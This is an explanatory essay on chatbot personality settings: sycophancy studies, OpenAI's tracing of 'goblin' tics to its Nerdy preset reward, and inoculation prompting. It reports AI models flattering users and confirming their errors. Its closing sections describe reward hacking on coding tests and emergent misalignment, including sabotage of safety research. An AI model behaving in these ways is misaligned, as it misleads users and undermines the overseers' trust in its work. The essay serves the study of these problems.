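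Steering a model against agreement can also make it less likely to correct its mistakes. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), steering stopped the small model Qwen3-4B from abandoning correct answers under pushback, which it had done 6.1% of the time. But the rate at which it corrected wrong answers also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and overall accuracy did not change. The researchers then tried steering only when the model's first answer was probably right. This raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points in Qwen3-4B and 1.0 in a larger model, because they couldn't predict well enough which answers were right.

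Steering empathy also has side effects. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) could reliably raise or lower empathy in several models, but its components were only partly separable, so steering one shifted others. Steering may eventually give developers finer control than prompting does, but so far there is little evidence that it can leave everything else unchanged.

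### What to publish for each position

A developer that promises the same capabilities at every level of warmth could support the claim with measurements. It would run the same prompts at low, default and high warmth and report, for each:

- how warm people find the answers, and how often the chatbot ignores or misdescribes feelings that a user has shared
- the error rate on free-form factual questions in four versions: plain, with an expression of sadness, with a false belief, and with both
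- how often the chatbot abandons a right answer when the user merely objects, and how often it corrects a wrong one when the user gives a good reason
- how often it endorses a bad plan or harmful behavior when someone asks for personal advice
- how often it declines to answer, since the Oxford study left refusals out of most of its error rates and a change in them could hide a change in accuracy.

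The four versions of the factual questions need separate error rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that high warmth raises errors from 10% to 12% on plain questions and from 20% to 30% on questions that contain a false belief. If only one question in twenty contains a false belief, the overall error rate rises from 10.5% to 12.9%, which looks minor. Separate rates would show the much larger increase, ten percentage points, for people who are already mistaken.

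Each set of results should also name the model version and the date, because "more warm" is relative to a default that keeps changing.

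## What people choose when an AI flatters them

Publishing error rates for each level of warmth might not change which level people pick. Test users seemed to like OpenAI's flattering ChatGPT update before its release in April 2025, and a warm setting that agrees with users' mistakes could be popular too. Offering that setting meets a legitimate preference if people choose it because they want an agreeable assistant, but it presents a fault as an option if they choose it because they can't tell what the assistant is doing.

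### When a choice is evidence of a preference

A choice is good evidence of a preference if the person choosing can see how the options differ and is the one who suffers if they choose badly. Someone who turns off emojis meets both conditions, since emojis are easy to see and the user is usually the only person who reads the answers.

Flattery makes the first condition hard to meet. Suppose a person asks two assistants about ten quarrels. The person believes they were right in all ten, but they were wrong in three. A candid assistant judges all ten correctly, while a flattering one always takes the person's side.

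| | Candid assistant | Flattering assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that are correct | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Verdicts that seem correct to the user | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The user may choose the flattering assistant because they want accuracy and it seems more accurate. Someone who knowingly wanted agreement would make the same choice, so the choice alone doesn't show which the user wanted.

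The second condition can also fail. A quarrel involves another person, who has no say in the setting and may never get an apology.

### Flattering advice about conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 11,587 prompts. These were general requests for advice, statements describing harmful or dishonest actions, and posts by people who asked a Reddit forum whether they were in the wrong and were judged to be.

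The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% seems to be a difference in percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero and the models' rate was 51%. The rates count only answers that explicitly took a side, which most answers to the general requests did not.

Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants then measured the effects on people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit, again with the user in the wrong, and read an answer that either endorsed or criticized their actions. One of these experiments also varied whether the answer's tone was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. The other varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight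 rounds.

The table shows the estimated effects of the flattering version on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Reading, tone varied | Reading, source varied | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
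| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to return for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these effects were statistically significant. In the live chat, which is closest to ordinary use, willingness to repair the relationship fell by about 10% and the wish to return to the AI rose by about 13%. Participants in the reading experiments also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. About 75% apologized or admitted fault after a critical answer, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

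These results are good evidence that flattery can affect someone other than the user. They are weaker evidence that people prefer flattery to balanced advice, because the alternative in every experiment was disapproval. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version, partly because people often took "neutral" answers as approval. In the live chat, nobody established who had been in the wrong, so some participants may have deserved the support they got.

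### Choosing between styles

A later study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), did include a neutral option. In it, 500 people each discussed a personal situation with three versions of GPT-4o, for three turns per version. One version affirmed the user's views, one challenged them and one stayed impartial. Participants knew the versions only as Models A, B and C, and afterwards picked the one they would most want to keep talking to.

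People chose the affirming version 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best. They were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice, and those who chose the challenging version were more likely to call its advice objective.

Most people liked being affirmed, and their reasons suggest they weren't simply mistaking affirmation for better advice. But 45.4% chose one of the other versions, and people chose after a few minutes, without a description of how the three versions differed.

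Some drawbacks appear too slowly for anyone to weigh them after three turns. Another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues split 1,364 people between the three chatbot versions and a group with no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal topics with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. Users of the affirming version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one, though the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had listed the measure as exploratory.

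### More flattery than the default

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with a more flattering one. Its 1,510 participants each faced 10 of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger or how much tax someone owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after chatting with the ordinary chatbot, or after chatting with a version instructed to help them feel confident in that leaning.

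The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. The figure was 77% for the more flattering version.

The gap between people who leaned in opposite directions was not measurably wider after a chat with the more flattering chatbot than when people decided alone. Flattery should have widened the gap if it pushes people further in the direction they already favor. The gap was 1.03 standard deviations for people who decided alone and about 1.00 after a chat with the flattering version, a difference that is not statistically significant. The ordinary chatbot drew people together, narrowing the gap to 0.81. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap.

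The ordinary chatbot seems to have helped because it also supplied facts and some opposing arguments. On tasks with a correct answer, it made people more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it, but react when there is more than they are used to. They warn against assuming that this carries over to personal conflicts, where people care more about being right.

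Participants did not want the extra flattery. On five-point scales, they rated the more flattering version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, though this difference was not significant at the 5% level. For a random 1% of participants, one of their answers to this last question could determine which chatbot they got in their final chat.

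These differences are so small that many participants may not have noticed the change. They knew the chatbots might differ in style, but not that the difference was flattery. But they were 5.6 points more likely to ask for the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the default, an "objective" version told to put accuracy before agreement, and two versions with increasing levels of flattery. On five-point scales, people rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the default on respect, 0.64 lower on satisfaction and 0.52 lower on trust. Ratings of the two flattering versions did not differ significantly from those of the default.

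In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers to factual questions. The objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the most flattering version 8.7%.

The studies fit together fairly well. People seem to like an agreeable chatbot more than a critical one, but gain little from extra flattery once the default is agreeable. Developers therefore have little evidence that users want a "more agreement" setting. A "more candid" setting poses a harder problem because it might be unpopular even with people who would benefit from it.

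### Whether people recognize flattery

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire for rating how sycophantic a chatbot is. During its development, 877 participants read other people's conversations with chatbots and rated the chatbot's behavior. The final version has eight items in three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement.

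Readers could tell flattering chatbots from challenging ones. On a 1-to-5 scale, the flattering ones averaged 4.09 and the challenging ones 2.70. In a second sample, the averages were 3.94 and 2.92. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen rating of a flattering chatbot would be higher than one of a challenging chatbot about 95% of the time in the first sample and 87% in the second.

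The parts of sycophancy had quite different relationships with what readers thought of the chatbot. The table gives correlations from both samples.

| Part of the scale | Example item | Trust | Wish to use the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | "Supported A's viewpoint" | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.07 |
| Obsequiousness | "Showed excessive flattery" | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.18, −0.23 |
| Excitement | "Was enthusiastic about the conversation" | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.29, 0.32 |

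Readers tended to dislike obvious flattery and like enthusiasm, while uncritical agreement made almost no difference. This matters for settings because uncritical agreement is the most likely of the three to confirm a mistake. A developer who responded only to complaints might remove the flattery and leave the agreement.

The readers had several advantages over an ordinary user. The conversations came from chatbots instructed to be clearly agreeable or challenging, the questionnaire named the behavior to look for, and the chatbots were not flattering the readers. Rehani and colleagues suggest that the person being flattered may notice it less, because agreement seems appropriate to someone who thinks they are right.

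The Cheng experiments offer some support for this. Participants often described flattering chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and those who thought their adviser was more objective were also more strongly affected by flattery. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 participants. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* quotes the researchers' conclusion that people show a "preference for and blindness to sycophantic AI".

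An assistant can also mislead people without praising them, by choosing examples that fit what they already believe. Users can't easily judge what they lose by not seeing other examples. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked people to discover a hidden rule, which was that the numbers were even. Of the people who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% discovered it, nearly five times the share among those who worked with a default GPT chatbot. The default chatbot's effect was indistinguishable from that of a chatbot told to confirm the user's guess.

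### A kind tone or a confirmed mistake

People who choose an agreeable assistant may want kindness, agreement or both. Some participants quoted in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) wanted an AI to "admit when it's uncertain", and others wanted it to be "soft spoken" and considerate of people's feelings. An assistant could do all of this and still tell someone that they owe a friend an apology.

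The experiments suggest that people are drawn to an AI's agreement, not only to its warm tone. When Cheng and colleagues varied tone and agreement separately, agreement made people more willing to return, but a warm tone had no significant effect. Tone also didn't significantly change how much flattery affected people's judgments. Ibrahim and colleagues gave their three chatbots the same instructions about tone, and most people still chose the one that affirmed them.

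Naveed and Fain did not separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of how the chatbot expressed it. Their objective chatbot had instructions to be respectful, but people may still have disliked its tone. A developer could check this by testing a version that makes the same corrections more gently.

Wanting agreement is different from wanting one's errors confirmed. The user in the example of the ten quarrels enjoys being told they were right in all ten, but might be dismayed to learn that the assistant would have said so even if they had been wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that in existing human comparisons, people had a modest preference for validating answers, which was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

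Survey answers support the same conclusion. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted in AI. This is easy to say in a survey, where nobody has to hear an unwelcome truth, but it is some evidence that people expect the agreement they enjoy to be honest.

### The case for letting people choose

Adults are entitled to seek encouragement, even from a biased source, as they often do when they take a quarrel to a sympathetic friend. But a single default can't suit everyone. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who valued its validation and said it helped their mental health. Others felt that praise from a chatbot that would validate anything was meaningless, and some lost confidence in their work when they realized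 the praise was flattery.

An explicit choice is also more transparent than a hidden default. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, and every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. People who never change a setting therefore already get some flattery, and most were never asked whether they want it. With a clearly labeled control, they would at least know that the behavior exists and can be changed.

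A developer also can't easily work out each person's preference without asking. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen and Zheng, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said mattered to them with how they rated 29,347 chatbot answers. People differed consistently in how much they rewarded features such as length, but the median person had only six conversations, too few to estimate those differences well.

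This is a strong argument for candid labels and a setting that offers encouragement, but a weaker one for a setting that changes the chatbot's verdicts on quarrels. People can usually tell that a sympathetic friend is biased, whereas they may take a chatbot for an impartial judge. Although OpenAI's rules let users ask explicitly for flattery, the other person in a quarrel hasn't agreed to it. The harm from one conversation is probably small, but a saved setting would apply to every quarrel the user brings to the chatbot.

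Disclosure might not solve the problem either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people. Some saw a label disclosing that they were talking to an AI, some a warning about sycophancy, and some a warning that also described its effects on relationships and well-being. Warnings about sycophancy changed how people saw the chatbot and made them depend on it less, but did not reduce its influence on them.

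That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people discount flattery when they expect it. One possible explanation is that a general warning doesn't tell users which answers to distrust, or by how much. If so, a user who deliberately chose a flattering assistant would in one sense have given informed consent, but particular answers would still mislead them.

### What use of the settings could show

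OpenAI does not appear to have published how many ChatGPT users change its warmth control or choose a preset personality. Such figures would show how many people keep the default, but they would be weak evidence of whether those people like it. Someone may keep the default warmth because it suits them, because they have never opened the menu, or because they don't know what the control does.

A developer could test whether users prefer a setting or just haven't changed it by randomly assigning new users different defaults. In a hypothetical test, half start with normal warmth and half with high warmth. If 95% of each group keep their default, the default largely determines which setting people use. If 30% of the high-warmth group turn warmth down and only 5% of the normal group turn it up, more people probably prefer the normal level. The test would show which level of warmth people like,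 but not whether they know how it affects the answers.

Researchers could repeat the choice experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues with plain descriptions in place of the letters A, B and C. One might read "takes your side, including when you are wrong", and another "is kind, but tells you when it disagrees". Participants would also see how each assistant had handled a few cases in which the participants had made a clear mistake. If most still chose the first assistant for advice about their own conflicts, the preference for flattery would be real, though the harm to other people would remain. If most switched to the second, the first assistant's popularity without a label would be poor evidence for offering it as a setting.

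## ChatGPT's Nerdy personality and the spread of goblins

Training a model to support a setting can affect people who never choose that setting. From late 2025, ChatGPT increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) traces the habit to the training for Nerdy, one of ChatGPT's preset personalities. Unlike length and warmth, which were existing features that developers made adjustable, Nerdy began as a setting, and training for it created the artifact.

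### How OpenAI traced the habit

When GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked the investigators to check for both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

Those figures don't show how common the words were, because a large percentage rise can start from almost nothing. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression only weakly tied to what the conversation needs, and warns that raw frequency alone is not enough to identify one. People do sometimes ask about goblins, so some mentions would be relevant. OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

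GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase in goblin mentions in early 2026, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses using the Nerdy personality. Those responses made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as other responses. If the increase had come from a general internet trend, the mentions would have been spread more evenly.

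The cluster alone doesn't prove that training was the cause. The preset's system prompt told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise", which OpenAI accepts as part of the explanation. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also talk more about fantasy games.

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward for encouraging the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets or the size of the score difference.

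Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to favor playfulness. A paired test that replaced only the creature with another metaphor could show whether the reward favored the word itself. The habit could spread in either case. Shapira and colleagues proved that training can make a feature more common simply because it tends to appear in high-scoring answers.

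Even a slight bias in the scores may be enough to pass on a trait. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which a trait of the AI judge passed to the model it was scoring. The researchers split the judge's scores into a part shared with a second judge and a part that reflected the differences between the two. The differences made up only a few percent of the reward's variance, but removing them stopped the transfer.

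OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But it found that as creature words became more common in answers written with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same relative proportion in answers written without it.

### Two routes out of the preset

The same relative rise can mean very different numbers of goblins. Suppose, with invented figures, that 4% of Nerdy answers and 0.05% of other answers mention a goblin. Training then changes something the model uses under every prompt, doubling the odds of a goblin everywhere. The rates become 7.7% and 0.1%. In a million answers, of which 25,000 are Nerdy, that adds goblins to about 920 Nerdy answers and about 490 others. Few users of the default would notice the change, but together they would get about a third of the extra goblins.

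That route works within a single training run, while the other spreads goblins from one model to the next. Developers often take answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning and reuse them for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. If those answers contain goblins, the next model mentions goblins more often from the start, which gives a reward that favors them more chances to reinforce them. OpenAI describes this loop in five steps, but has stronger evidence for some steps than for others.

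| Step | OpenAI's evidence | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI rewards a playful style | It designed the reward | Known |
| Some rewarded answers contain creature words | The audit of reward scores | Measured |
| The model uses the words more often | Mention rates during training, with and without the prompt | Measured |
| Its answers become examples for fine-tuning | A search found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's data | Partly measured, with no count or origin given |
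| The next model picks up the habit from those examples | GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 | Inferred |

The rise in GPT-5.5 is weaker support for the last step than it looks, because the published account does not separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the reused answers. ChatGPT never offered Nerdy with GPT-5.5, so the preset's prompt can't explain the increase. But OpenAI started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so the faulty reward may still have been in use.

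OpenAI also reports no comparison with a model trained without the Nerdy reward. Some other change during the same training could have made creature words more common with and without the prompt. Transfer seems more likely because the Nerdy reward stood out so clearly in the audit, but OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

### A test on two small models

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied when a habit learned under one system prompt spreads to others. They used the first sentence of OpenAI's prompt to have a small model answer ordinary questions as a nerdy mentor, and told it to mention a goblin in every answer. They then fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on those answers, using a different system prompt in each run.

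In one experiment, they trained the model on the goblin answers with no system prompt, then trained it again with a persona prompt. The table shows how often the model mentioned goblins, averaged over three persona prompts.

| Training | With the persona prompt | With other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

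A habit trained under a persona therefore does not always spread beyond it. When the model learned the habit only under a persona, it almost never mentioned goblins outside that persona. Once the habit was part of the model's default behavior, further training under a persona raised the rate of goblin mentions outside it by another 21.6 points. This fits the loop OpenAI described, in which goblins in general training data would make later personality training more likely to spread them.

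Habits also stayed more closely tied to their prompts when those prompts were further from the default. Zhao and colleagues measured this distance by comparing the model's internal activity under each prompt with its activity under no system prompt. Across four habits, the average correlation between distance and how narrowly the habit stayed with its prompt was 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. When Qwen learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", it did so in 56.0% of answers with that prompt and 39.4% with other prompts. Adding a penalty for changing the model's answers under the default prompt cut the second figure to 4.5%.

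These results make it harder to explain why OpenAI saw goblins spread within a single run under a prompt as distinctive as Nerdy's. The training method may be the reason, because Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit by imitation, while OpenAI rewarded it. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a coding model that learned to cheat in 49.8% of answers under a programmer prompt also cheated in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade it. But cheating is a different kind of habit, and the programmer prompt was much blander than Nerdy's. A closer test would be to reward a playful style under the Nerdy prompt and count goblins under the default prompt.

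### Removing the goblins

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Retiring Nerdy removed the prompt that brought out most of the goblins, but it could not undo what the model had already learned. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples containing creature words. The search had also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

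Filtering the training data may not fully remove a quirk. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), researchers trained student models on the outputs of teacher models with 14 different quirks. When they deleted every example that openly showed the quirk, the students, when questioned, still reported having it about as often as without the filtering. These self-reports may not match how the students write, and the effect was smaller when the student was Llama-8B. OpenAI also removed the reward, so it did not rely on the filter alone.

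These changes came too late to affect GPT-5.5. OpenAI's employees noticed its frequent mentions of goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, and the company added an instruction to the prompt. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice and told the model never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant.

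OpenAI then published a command for people who wanted the goblins back. It copies GPT-5.5's instructions, deletes every line that contains "goblins" and starts Codex with the rest. This turned the artifact into a setting that is off by default. The setting is transparent, because anyone who runs the command knows what they will get. It may also have helped to turn the fault into a joke. TechRadar's *Sam Altman just dropped a big hint that GPT-6 is coming soon* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hinted soon afterward at a GPT-6 "with extra goblins".

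Researchers could also use the command to measure how much of the habit the instruction was suppressing, by giving Codex the same tasks with and without the instruction and counting how often it mentions creatures.

OpenAI's account ends with GPT-5.5, so it has no results from a model trained after the repairs. *AI Tells* (2026), by the marketing firm Graphite, includes GPT-6 Astra in its comparison and reports that the word choice of GPT models has been moving further from human writing. Its measure covers vocabulary broadly and does not track goblins specifically, but the result suggests that removing one tic has not made the models' word choice more natural overall.

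### Doubts about the explanation

The Codex instruction became public shortly before OpenAI explained it, and outsiders offered their own theories. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on a discussion forum, collects several. Arena had confirmed the habit from its own traffic, where GPT-5.5 ran without the instruction. But in the post's tests, simple chats rarely produced a goblin. When asked what they would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were given ten attempts each and never mentioned goblins. The post took this as evidence against the theory that the habit was an artifact of RLHF, and leaned toward the view that coding personas sometimes bring it out.

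Ten attempts are too few to rule out a rare tic. If a model mentions goblins in one answer in a hundred, ten answers will include no goblins about 90% of the time. Several of the other tests asked for a single word, which leaves no room for a metaphor. A later update to the post links to OpenAI's account and credits the blogger Scott Alexander with being right.

Alexander had guessed that a couple of human raters "must have been really into" goblin imagery and that training had magnified their taste. OpenAI confirmed that training had magnified a preference for goblins, but not that the preference came from raters. It identified the reward that favored creature words but didn't explain why the reward favored them. Christoph Riedl, a researcher quoted by Northeastern Global News (2026), also thought that human feedback was the likely source. If raters did like the goblins, the reward reflected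 a real taste, though one that few people would want in every conversation. The reward may not have reflected anyone's taste if a language model did the scoring.

Removing a reward stops it from doing more damage, but without knowing how the preference got into it, OpenAI can't be sure that its other personality rewards are free of similar preferences.

### How the preset helped and harmed

Nerdy made the cause much easier to find. It marked a small group of responses that OpenAI could compare with all the others, and it had its own reward, which OpenAI could audit separately. If OpenAI had rewarded the same playful style in ChatGPT's default personality, the goblins would have appeared across all responses, with no group standing out. Even so, OpenAI found the link to Nerdy only about four months after the first count.

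The investigation also depended on someone noticing an odd word, and OpenAI found the other creatures only after it had started looking for goblins. The blogger Bogdanovici points out that "goblin" is easy to search for, while the same training could have passed on sentence patterns, a type of humor or a reluctance to be negative. A simple word search would not reveal that a model had become slightly less willing to criticize.

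Training for the Nerdy preset also affected ChatGPT's default responses, so people could not avoid its effects by leaving the personality menu alone. About a third of goblin mentions came from responses without Nerdy, although some of those mentions were surely legitimate. Retiring the preset did not help default users who moved on to GPT-5.5.

The harm was small because a stray mention of a goblin rarely misleads anyone. If a preset's reward for warmth also favored agreement, a leak from that preset could be more serious. Style may be especially hard to contain. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) trained models to show certain behaviors only when the prompt contained a special marker. Harmful behavior mostly appeared only with the marker, but writing styles appeared almost as strongly without it.

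As with a length penalty, a developer could check for such a leak by training a second version without the preset's reward and comparing the two, here at the default setting. OpenAI's before-and-after counts approximated this comparison for two words, but only after users had complained.

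## Asking for the exploit during training: inoculation prompting

The goblin habit spread beyond the prompt under which OpenAI had rewarded it, but a prompt can sometimes keep a learned habit from spreading. Inoculation prompting is a training method that relies on this. A developer who expects training to teach a bad habit adds an instruction to the training prompts that requests or permits the habit, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in October 2025, in separate papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*.

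Developers use the instruction during training, and users never see it. With a user-facing setting, the request is present whenever the model answers the user who chose that setting.

### The same answers with and without a request to agree

Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B Instruct, a small chatbot from Google, on 1,000 examples in which a user proposes an answer for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The proposed answer is always correct, and the response praises the user and then works through the arithmetic. A model could fit these examples by learning to check the arithmetic or by learning to agree with whatever the user proposes. The researchers wanted it to learn only the first.

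Inoculated training used the same user messages and answers as ordinary training but added a sentence to the prompt, such as "Behave as if the above solution is correct." The researchers then removed that sentence and tested the models on users who were wrong, such as one who claims that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 36 is 6, when it is 12. Most of the prompts that asserted the user was right, or told the model to act as if they were, made the trained model less likely to confirm such mistakes, including on other kinds of task. Most of these prompts also slightly lowered accuracy on the original task.

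In another test, the researchers left the training unchanged and warned the finished model that the user might be wrong. The best of seven warnings reduced sycophancy only a little. Users could write such a warning themselves, but for this small model, at least, it reduced sycophancy less than changing the training prompts did.

The method is sensitive to wording. Changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made the prompt much less effective. Training with prompts that asked for praise made the model praise less, but it still agreed with wrong answers. A developer who inoculated only against excessive praise could therefore end up with a chatbot that confirms mistakes in a more neutral tone.

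### Why asking for a habit might prevent it

Training changes a model to the extent that its own answers differ from the training answers. If the prompt already makes the model agree with the user, Wichers and colleagues argue, there is little pressure for agreement to become a general habit. They express this as a rough formula:

change in the habit without the prompt = k × (level in the training answers − level the prompt produces before training)

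Here k measures how much of the training effect carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it. It was close to 1 in a test of GPT-4.1 mini on eight traits, including brevity, confidence and empathy.

As a made-up example, suppose a model initially agrees with 20% of users' mistakes, the training answers agree with 90% of them, and k is 1.

| Instruction during training | Agreement it produces before training | Change from training | Agreement afterward, without the instruction |
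|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | +70 points | 90% |
| Weak request to agree | 60% | +30 points | 50% |
| Strong request to agree | 90% | 0 | 20% |

A developer can therefore try candidate prompts on the untrained model and pick the one that brings out the habit most strongly. This takes little compute but is not very reliable. In the sycophancy experiment, the correlation between how much agreement a prompt produced and how well it inoculated was 0.57. Prompts that produced no extra agreement never worked, but three that produced a lot also worked poorly.

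The formula also predicts side effects, since a request for one trait can bring out another. When the training answers were both playful and brief, a request for brevity kept the model from learning brevity, but it still learned almost all of the playfulness. When the answers were both empathetic and playful, a request for playfulness also kept the model from learning empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic. A developer who wanted warmth without flattery might run into the same problem.

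Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that the prompt works by making the training answers less surprising. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters, under the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When tested without the instruction, the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

Riché and Warncke (2026) argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that part of the effect has a simpler cause: the model can learn to treat any fixed sentence in the training prompts, even an irrelevant one, as a cue, and show what it has learned only when that sentence is present. Removing the sentence can therefore suppress the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. Varying the wording during training weakened the cue but often brought back the unwanted trait. Irrelevant instructions did little in the sycophancy experiment,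 so cues alone can't explain that result, but they may explain much of the effect in other setups.

### Reward hacking in supervised training

Wichers and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen 2 7B, a small open model, on programming answers that passed the test shown in the prompt without solving the problem. They then counted how many of the model's answers also passed two hidden tests. Models whose training prompts asked for such shortcuts hacked less and wrote more correct programs than models trained without the request. With two of the four requests, the model solved more problems than it had before training, although every training example was a hack. The researchers think it learned from the examples how to follow instructions and write valid code.

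Tan and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, leads it to give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. They used three datasets, one of them made up of reward hacks, and added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts. This greatly reduced the wider misalignment, but the models still showed the narrow fault when tested without the prompt. The researchers suggest the narrow fault remained because the prompt described malice rather than the fault itself.

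General prompts like this one may not be enough for realistic data. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment generalization?* (Jose, 2026) reports that simple prompts that worked in toy setups did not scale. A developer then has to know before training what the model is likely to learn, which is difficult for a fault that nobody has noticed yet.

### Permission to hack in reinforcement learning

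Both October papers covered only supervised training. Anthropic tested the method in reinforcement learning in its November 2025 paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Models that learned to hack coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that telling the models during training that hacking was acceptable reduced this wider misalignment by 75 to 90%. The models still hacked, but Anthropic believes the permission interrupted a link, learned earlier from human text, between cheating and bad character in general. Anthropic started using the technique to train Claude.

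*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3 70B, using 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and five training runs per condition. Without permission to hack, the models became more misaligned as they learned to hack. With a prompt that included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", they still learned to hack but scored about the same on misalignment tests as models that had never learned to hack.

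The researchers then tried giving permission in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. Afterward, the model described hacking favorably, even when challenged. But once it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models that had received neither the documents nor permission. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A model's approval of a behavior is therefore weak evidence of how training on that behavior will affect it. The document training was probably small compared with what a developer would use to teach a model its written rules, so the result may not apply to training at that scale.

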